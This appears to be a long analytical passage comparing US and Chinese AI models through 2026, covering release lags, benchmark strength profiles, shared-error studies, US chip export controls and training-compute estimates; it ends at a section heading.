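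By the end of 2026, the best US open-weight model had fallen about three months behind the best Chinese one, and both trailed closed US models. On December 3, Raschka placed the strongest US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier and the strongest Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind.

Ergo's lag doesn't measure US ability, since the strongest US models are closed. In China, open-weight models are about as far behind as the country as a whole. The closed Chinese models in Epoch's data from spring 2026 are consistent with this. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through the company's own service, scored 149.1, while Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 three weeks later.

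## What do release dates show, and what do they hide?

Release dates allow a more concrete comparison than an index, which gives one lag for everything a model can do. For each US advance, we can measure the time between its release and that of the first Chinese model that matched it.

| US advance | First US release | First Chinese match | Lag | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months | Epoch Capabilities Index |
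| Reasoning (OpenAI's o1-preview) | September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 20, 2025 | 130 days | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |
| Agentic coding (Claude Opus 4.5) | November 24, 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | Four benchmarks of agentic work |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights on November 4, 2026 | 64 days | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

The lags fall from 14 months to two, but they were measured on three different scales. Only Raschka's two figures, 130 days and 64 days, are directly comparable.

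### What the followers had to work out

OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish a full recipe for any of these models, but Chinese companies never had to start from nothing.

When GPT-4 came out, its main ingredients were public: the transformer design, training on enormous amounts of text, and further training on human preferences. Other developers therefore knew roughly what to build, but OpenAI's technical report left out the model's size, data and training method. Moonshot and DeepSeek both started in 2023, so they spent some of the 14 months setting up their companies.

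OpenAI said it had taught o1 to reason using reinforcement learning, the reward-based kind of post-training. It didn't share the details, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek worked out its own version in about four months and then published the method, so the next followers, including American ones, had much more information to work from than DeepSeek did.

By the time of Opus 4.5, the general method for training agents was also public. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why US models have pulled ahead again, describes how a model repeatedly attempts tasks in real or simulated software environments and learns from the feedback. But Anthropic kept its own tasks and training data private, and these are expensive to recreate.

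The measured lag also depends on what counts as an advance, as Opus 4.5 shows. Released on November 24, 2025, it scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index, no better than GPT-5 from that August and four points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. scaling01 nevertheless sees a possible change of trend at that release, because agents became much more useful. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 passed the scores of both Opus 4.5, less than five months after its release, and GPT-5, more than eight months after its release.

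Kimi K3.1 Pro is a different case, because Moonshot had done much of the work before Fable 5.1 came out. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, and Moonshot had launched K3 almost seven weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5.1. So the 64 days can't be the time Moonshot needed to study Fable 5.1 and reproduce it. The two companies were probably working on similar things at once, and Anthropic finished first.

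DeepSeek-R1 had a similar head start, since DeepSeek built it on a base model it had released the month before. In both cases the follower added post-training to a model it already had. But matching GPT-4 took a large new pretraining run. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the lag depends more on how much of the model the follower has to rebuild than on whether the leader publishes its method.

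Lists like this one are biased because they start from US advances, so China can only come second, while a list of Chinese advances would show US companies following. 祁 points out that US companies have adopted Chinese ideas for making models cheaper to run, and some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost as well as ability.

### Why the lag moves in steps

Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Fable 5.1 had changed. The calculation explains the difference:

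lag on day d = d − T(s)

Here s is the follower's score and T(s) is the day when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. For K3.1 Pro, T(s) is September 1, and it stays there until the release of a better follower moves it to a later date. The lag therefore grew by 29 days in the 29 days between Raschka's two counts.

New US releases have no effect on this count. By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led K3.1 Pro by 368 points to 337, but the lag would still have been 93 days if Anthropic had released nothing since September.

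The starting lag also depends on which release date is used. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model through its own service on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. Using the October 23 date, the lag was only 52 days. This date is fairer for comparing countries, because the US models' dates also mark when customers could first use them. The later date is the right one for anyone who wants to run the model on their own machines.

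The lag on launch day understates the usual lag, and the understatement grows with the time between releases. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. If it kept releasing models at that interval, each new model started 64 days behind, and no other Chinese company did better in between, the lag would grow from 64 days at each launch to 163 days just before the next, with an average of about 114.

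### The lull of August to October 2026

In early August, Chinese companies seemed to be speeding up. Bloomberg's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* (2026) described a flurry of launches from Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Z.ai. By October, people in China were asking whether the country's models were finished.

In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on K3.1 Pro and the two-month lull in Chinese releases, 佘 (2026) reports that from late July Chinese developers released no new flagships, only "Flash" models, which put speed and low cost first. Over the same period, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon. Several top-ten lists became almost entirely American.

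佘 emphasises Chinese companies' shortage of chips and money, and considers it an achievement that they stay close to US companies at all. 佘 rejects some observers' conclusion that Chinese companies had relied on copying US models and were stuck once US companies made that harder, as well as others' doubts that open-weight models could ever overtake closed ones. In response, 佘 points to K3.1 Pro, which came out after US companies had tightened their defences against copying and was only three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

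Release timing offers a more ordinary explanation. Moonshot released K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, roughly three months apart, so it hardly paused. Several other Chinese companies had launched models at about the same time in the summer, and it isn't surprising that none had a new flagship ready by September. The US releases happened to fall in the gap between Chinese launches.

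Chinese scores had gone through a similar flat stretch in the second half of 2025. On Epoch AI's index, four leading Chinese models released between July and December all scored between 144.6 and 145.3, while the best US score rose from about 147 to 154. K2.6 then scored 151.6 in April 2026, so it would have been a mistake to conclude in December that China had stalled.

That precedent doesn't settle what came after October 2026. At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning, real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more non-public questions to its index. 祁 reports that K3.1 Pro, fourth on the old version, had fallen to twelfth by early December. It scored 47, against 65 for Fable 5.2, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. Some of the fall came from newer US models and the rest from the new tests. 祁 thinks these tests exposed a weakness that the old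 ones had hidden.

祁 asks whether the wider gap comes from release timing or from structural causes, such as tighter chip supply and US companies' use of their own models for research. 祁 suspects the second but concedes that there isn't enough evidence yet. Timing explains the autumn gap well enough, but not the 18-point gap on harder tests. Only the next round of Chinese flagship models can show whether that gap lasts.

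### Models that the public cannot use

Every date so far is the date of a public release. What matters for the question of who can build what is when a company had the model, and companies on both sides may have models for months before releasing them. If H is the time that a company holds a model back, then

lag between the labs = public lag + H(US) − H(China)

When US companies hold their models longer, the public lag is too short. When Chinese companies do, it is too long.

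The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that staff could use an early version from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, but offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The public had to wait for Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates is about one point weaker on Epoch's scale. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro is above Fable 5, so the wait for a Chinese model at that level depends heavily on where the count begins:

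| Start of the count | Date in 2026 | Days until K3.1 Pro went online |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff start using an early Mythos Preview | February 24 | 241 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for partners | April 7 | 199 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | June 9 | 136 |

The wait is therefore four and a half months by public dates and almost eight by the earliest private one. The longer figure overstates the gap because it compares a private American date with a public Chinese one, and Moonshot's staff must have had K3.1 Pro for some time before October 23. The February version may also have been weaker than the finished model, which is one reason scaling01 prefers the April date.

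A restricted model changes the backward-looking lag only when the follower has reached that model's level. Mythos did not affect scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 in July, because K3 was well below it. Mythos did lengthen the forward-looking lag, because it raised the level that Chinese companies still had to reach.

In the same article, scaling01 suggested that K3 seemed to have caught up only because US companies were holding back stronger models. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had presumably finished training, scaling01 argued, and releasing them would have ended the talk of parity. Both came out that September and were better than K3. But in October, Willison reports, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 53.

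Anthropic has long held models back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed its first Claude by about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI has also held a model back. It first presented o3 on December 20, 2024, but didn't release it until April 16, 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. The eight-month lag behind o3 at the end of 2025 becomes a full year if counted from the announcement, although OpenAI changed the model before release.

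Governments can add to the delay. Channels TV reported that President Trump had signed an order giving the US government 30 days to review the most powerful models before release. A release date can also overstate how much access people had. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the US government froze Anthropic's top models in June 2026, soon after Fable's launch, even though government agencies had tested and approved Fable.

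In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This makes H(US) longer. If other US companies did the same, Chinese models could catch up on public charts while the gap between the labs stayed the same. Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. A training delay slows the frontier itself, so any narrowing of the gap that results is real. The same applies to OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which Last Week in AI (2026) reported in August.

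Much less is known about H(China). No Chinese company has published a date like Anthropic's February 24. scaling01 believes that US companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, and that this could add another month to the real gap. This is one writer's opinion, but it is plausible for small companies that depend on new releases for attention.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data as a safety measure before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The public model is therefore weaker at hacking than the one Moonshot could have released, so hacking scores overstate how far Moonshot trails US models.

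For overall ability, most of the known release delays are at US labs. They range from six weeks, between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement, to three and a half months before the public got something similar. Unless Chinese companies also hold back finished models for that long, US labs are probably one to three months further ahead than public release dates suggest.

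## Do Chinese models have their own pattern of strengths, or that of an older US model?

If Chinese models only trail US models by some months, a Chinese and a US model with the same overall score should have the same strengths and weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this prediction well and Kimi K3 fits it badly, but US companies' models differ from one another in much the same way as Kimi K3 differs from them.

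### DeepSeek V4 Pro and a small OpenAI model

CAISI, which put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar overall ability. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. On each of the eight tests that both took, their scores differed by at most seven percentage points.

| Test | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
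|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% | 32% (estimated) | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, bug-fixing | 73% | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs (held out) | 41% | 44% | 60% |
| FrontierScience, expert science problems | 74% | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, mathematics | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 93% | 96% | 95% |
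| SMT 2025, mathematics | 92% | 96% | 94% |

The match is a little less impressive than it looks. On four of the eight tests, both models scored 87% or more, which left them little room to differ. V4 Pro's hacking score is only an estimate. The table also lacks a ninth test, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, because technical problems spoiled CAISI's run of GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro fell further behind Opus 4.6 on those puzzles than on any other test. CAISI had picked GPT-5.4 mini for a cost comparison after ruling out US models that did much worse than V4 Pro on public tests, so it was bound to score about as well as V4 Pro or better on those tests.

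The PortBench row is the most informative because PortBench is a held-out test and neither model came near the maximum score. The two models scored three points apart.

But GPT-5.4 mini is a small US model rather than an older one. It is a version of GPT-5.4, which was only about two months old at the time. The direct test of the lag view would compare V4 Pro with GPT-5, which CAISI considers its equal, but CAISI's table doesn't include GPT-5.

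Compared with Opus 4.6, DeepSeek's V4 Pro has nearly the same pattern of strengths as GPT-5.4 mini, a US model. V4 Pro beat Opus on all three mathematics competitions, although Opus was 199 points stronger overall, and trailed it by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and the puzzles. GPT-5.4 mini was within four points of Opus on all five science and mathematics tests, and slightly ahead on one of them, but was 14 points behind on hacking and 19 behind on PortBench. A good part of the unevenness therefore comes from the tests rather than from DeepSeek training its models for exams. Models at this level already answer almost all the exam questions correctly, while the harder, longer tasks still separate them from stronger models.

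### Kimi K3's lag varies by subject

Kimi K3 fits the lag view less well. It scored 1,679 in the ranking of web interfaces, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder. On the usual chess-style scale, a 48-point lead means voters would prefer K3's page to Fable's about 57 times in 100. scaling01 also places K3 at the frontier, together with Fable 5, in writing GPU kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out a calculation. Efficient kernels save chip time, so a company short of chips has a clear reason to want a model that writes them well.

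K3 did much worse in research mathematics. In early results from Epoch AI, scaling01 found that K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 Pro was then seven months old, older than the two OpenAI models just above and below K3 on the overall scale.

K3's higher published score on FrontierMath's hardest problems doesn't contradict this, because Epoch AI changed the test after GPT-5.2 Pro took it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5.2 Pro 31%, and K3 later scored about 39%. In between, on June 12, Epoch corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven more, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). OpenAI's access to some of the problems doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.2 Pro's result, since the model solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had seen and 10 of the 20 that it hadn't.

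The gap in hacking looks even larger. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and the best US models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best US models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed the simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest US models completed it in six and seven.

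Those comparisons are with the newest US models, which the lag view predicts will beat K3. A better test of that view is to compare K3 with US models from early 2026. Both institutes had judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which came out that winter. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests (32% against 24% on ExploitBench, and step 17 against step 11 in the network attack). That would put K3 less than six months behind in hacking, in line with its overall lag. The comparison is rough, because it links different sets of tests through GLM-5.2. Still, the huge gap in July is probably due more to how fast US models had improved at hacking since the winter than to a Chinese weakness.

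| Subject | Kimi K3 at launch | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Web interfaces | First, ahead of Fable 5 | None |
| GPU kernels | At the frontier with Fable 5 | About a month at most |
| Hacking | Above GLM-5.2, which was level with Opus 4.6 | Under six months |
| Overall, on Epoch's scale | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | About five months |
| Research mathematics | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than seven months |

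The lag ranges from zero to over seven months, but the lag view requires a steady L. No single older US model has K3's combination of strengths.

### The spread among US companies

US models don't all share one profile either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, compares K3 with several US models on 45 tests. Forty of these have scores for K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 of the 40, K3 falls between the two US models or ties with one of them. It beats both on ten and loses to both on eight. (Where Moonshot gives scores with and without tools, this count uses those without.)

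On the 38 tests scored out of 100, the two leading US models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, differ from each other by 4.6 points on average. K3 is closer to each of them, with an average difference of 3.1 points.

Some of the differences between US models are very large. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks for agents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40 and GPT-5.5 scored 14, although Artificial Analysis considered the two comparable overall. The Chinese models K3 and GLM-5.2 had a similar gap, scoring 42 and 13, so these scores don't separate the models by country.

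The main weakness of this comparison is that Moonshot chose the tests, and it left out FrontierMath and ExploitBench, on which K3 would have stood out. Moonshot also ran many of the tests itself, and it notes that Fable 5 dropped to a fallback on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, which may have lowered Fable's score. So the page shows that K3 has an ordinary profile in coding, office work and vision, but we can't tell from it whether the same is true in the missing subjects.

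Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from about the end of 2025, looks for patterns of strengths in a wider set of tests. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of the rest. The first sum captured about half of the variation, and every test counted positively in it, so it works as a measure of general ability. The second was high for models that did well on agentic tasks and badly on vision and hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

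The clearest difference in patterns of strengths in Epoch's data was between two San Francisco companies. It was only borderline significant, and it had changed by July 2026, when some Anthropic models scored close to 90% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. If a company can remove its best-known weakness in well under a year, K3's weakness in mathematics is poor evidence of a lasting national trait.

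A single score can still hide large differences in what models are good at. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports that model rankings on two benchmarks typically have a correlation of 0.79 if the benchmarks cover the same subject and 0.68 if they cover different ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These figures overstate how well a single score describes models, because a new model beats a very old one on almost anything. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each model four scores, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-and-answer tests. This version predicted missing test results much better than a single index did. But the researchers fitted it to human test-takers as well as models, and people find many puzzles easy that models find hard. Some of the improvement therefore comes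 from differences between people and machines, rather than between Chinese and US models.

### National difference, tuning or choice of product

Tuning for visible tests could explain part of K3's profile, such as its first place for web interfaces. It would also fit the longer lag on held-out tests in *How far behind are open models?*. But it doesn't fit K3's second place on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of office tasks, where K3 gained 732 points over Kimi K2.6 even though Moonshot had no questions to train on. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on similar office tasks, but to a customer, that is the same as training it to do the job.

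The choice of product explains more of the pattern. Moonshot says it designed K3 for long coding jobs, office work and reasoning. Customers pay for web pages, spreadsheets and legal documents, and few need research mathematics. Anthropic seems to have made a similar choice earlier, when its models were excellent at agentic coding and mediocre at mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as a small piece of evidence that skills are partly separate and that a developer has to pay for each one. If so, a company with a limited budget will build models with gaps in their skills, and those gaps will depend on what it sells.

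The gaps would point to a national pattern only if the same ones appeared in models from several Chinese companies and not in US models of similar ability. CAISI's table shows no sign of this for V4 Pro, except on the puzzles, for which GPT-5.4 mini has no score.

Performance outside English is a better candidate for a difference in kind. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated a set of agentic tasks into ten languages and tested seven models, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Every model did worse outside English. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8.8 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 9.1, while one of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 models lost 18.4. Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini in English but fell behind it in the other languages, so an English-only test would have ranked the two in the wrong order for most of the world's users.

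A time lag can't explain this kind of reversal. But the test included few Chinese models, and the Qwen model with the biggest loss is small. Caciolai and colleagues also had to run Kimi in a different agent program from the other models because it scored near zero in the usual one. Google's long investment in translation may explain Gemini's small loss just as well as anything about China does.

### The same answers and the same mistakes

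Two models can also reach the same score by getting different questions right, so some researchers compare models answer by answer.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to advertise iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and training on other models' outputs as possible causes.

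*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers are less dramatic than they sound. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when the ideas differ. The paper found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with clearly different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

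This criticism doesn't affect the near-tie between 0.82 and 0.81, since both figures come from the same requests. But if answers with different ideas already score 0.7, the scale has little room left to show a difference between countries, so the near-tie is less informative than it seems.

Shared mistakes are better evidence that two models are similar than shared answers are, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the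 time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models agreed most. On the smaller leaderboard, the models' accuracy mattered more than whether the same company had made them. Coming from the same company added about two percentage points to a pair's agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in the accuracy of just one of the models added more than five.

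Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would still give the same answer about 81% of the time. If they agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or a little under a half. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues also account for how confident each model is in each option. They found that similarity rises as models become more capable.

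Neither study separates Chinese models from US ones. Their results still fit a lag better than a difference in kind, because they suggest that a Chinese model's mistakes will become more like those of US models as it approaches the US level.

Makers do leave some mark. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether statements were true. They used the models' internal activity to read off each judgement. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. The practical effect was small, as their formula for the share of false statements that both models accept helps to explain:

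shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both models accept 20% of false statements, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%. In the experiment, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under a second way of reading the judgements, they didn't fall at all. National differences in error, if there are any, can be no larger than this modest difference between model families.

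### Studies that compare by country

A few studies from 2026 compare models by country, and two of them found a difference. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) asked six models to choose the English equivalent of Chinese internet slang. When the US models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they mostly picked an expression with a similar use but the wrong tone or meaning. Literal translations made up a larger share of errors for the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, and for a third, GLM-5.2, when the instructions were in English. Instructions in Chinese reduced that share for all six models.

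The other study, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), compared nine models' decisions about cancer treatment and found a cautious group and a more aggressive one. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 agreed with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus on about 80% of verdicts, almost the same rate as with its predecessor, GLM-5. The study describes the cautious group as open-weight and the aggressive one as closed, but Qwen 3.6 Plus is closed, so "Chinese" may describe these three models better than "open". This is the best evidence here for a shared Chinese profile, although it comes from one branch of medicine, and the cautious models also scored lower than the best closed one.

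Culture explains the differences less well. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) gave psychological tasks to Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models often differed in the opposite direction from Chinese and American people. For example, ERNIE was more likely to treat a big smile as ideal, which is usually an American preference. With only one model from each country, the study can't separate a national difference from a difference between Baidu and OpenAI. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) cites a finding by Haslett and colleagues that Chinese-made models' answers to moral questions are closer to those of Western populations than to those of Chinese populations, even in Mandarin.

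Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, measured how much Chinese companies' models differ from each other, a control that most comparisons lack. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. One OpenAI model turned all the strategies into code, so that the models' programming skill wouldn't affect the result. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated small populations in which successful strategies spread, 500 times for each condition.

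In the basic version of the game, aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs for Qwen and 9% for DeepSeek. Four of the six pairs of Chinese models differed significantly. The average was 5.0% both for the Chinese models and for Western models in earlier experiments. The exact tie is partly luck, because the earlier experiments used different models to write the code, but the differences among the four Chinese companies don't depend on that comparison.

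## What have limits on chips done to Chinese models?

Chinese AI companies build varied models, but all of them have fewer advanced chips than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This shortage could make their models lag behind, differ in kind, or both. A company with less compute tends to train a weaker model, and its engineers also have more reason to look for designs that companies with more compute can do without.

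### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the US government barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the originals but exchange data with other chips more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A year later the US restricted these chips too, and Nvidia designed the H20 for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the H20's arithmetic power at about 15% of the newer H200's. But the H20 has fast memory, so it is much better at answering users' requests than at training models.

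The policy has changed several times since. The US stopped H20 sales in April 2025, then allowed them again in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. This was a bigger concession, because the H200 is good at both training and serving. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law the following January. Officials now judge each application separately instead of refusing by default, and China may receive at most half as many units of a chip as US customers.

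Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In July, a US official spoke of a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

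By then, both Washington and Beijing were limiting the supply. The Chinese government wants companies to depend less on US technology, and it withheld approval for large-scale imports. As a result, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of such chips to China in the previous quarter, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

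The newest US rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and covers rented chips. Earlier controls applied to physical shipments, so a Chinese company could legally use chips in Malaysia that it couldn't bring home. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) calls this one of the loopholes many US lawmakers wanted to close. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier model needs. The rule is too recent to have affected any model released by early December.

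### How much compute each country has

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of an H100. ChinaTalk added up every known way for Chinese companies to get chips:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
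| Total | About 2.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's AI compute, and ChinaTalk's 90% confidence range for it is 1.8 to 4.8 million. The biggest uncertainties are in rented and smuggled chips. For smuggling alone, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI also used customs and production records to estimate where chips have gone since 2022. It put 72% of the compute in the US and about 10% in China. The figure for China excludes rented chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's total would be 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's compute, which agrees well with Epoch's estimate.

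The national totals don't show how much any one company has. Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That is nearly twice ChinaTalk's figure for all of China, which Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and many others share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

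### How much compute the models took to train

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models vary greatly in reliability. Those it marks "Confident" should be right to within a factor of about three, those marked "Likely" to within a factor of ten, and those marked "Speculative" to within a factor of thirty.

| Model | First release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
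| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | Confident | 137 (March 2025 version) |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 15 | Speculative | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145 |

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to check the figure for its training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). OpenAI has published neither number for GPT-5, so the apparent nineteenfold gap between GPT-5 and V3 could be several times too large or too small. Some of the gap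 also comes from the growth of training budgets in the eight months between the two releases.

The same approximation gives a rough figure for Kimi K3, a 2026 model. Thezvi calculates that K3 has about 50 billion active parameters. If that is right, and Moonshot trained it on 15 to 36 trillion tokens, the range for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, then pre-training took 4.5 to 11 × 10^24 operations. Even the top of that range is only a sixth of the estimate for GPT-5, which was almost a year older than K3. The calculation leaves out post-training, which now takes much more computation than it used to. Moonshot AI gives no figure for the extra post-training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro.

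Compute is a poor predictor of how individual models rank. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1 but scored slightly lower, and GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. GPT-5 and Grok 4 are both American, so a company's methods matter a lot even where chips are plentiful.

### Why a shortage of chips can look like a steady lag

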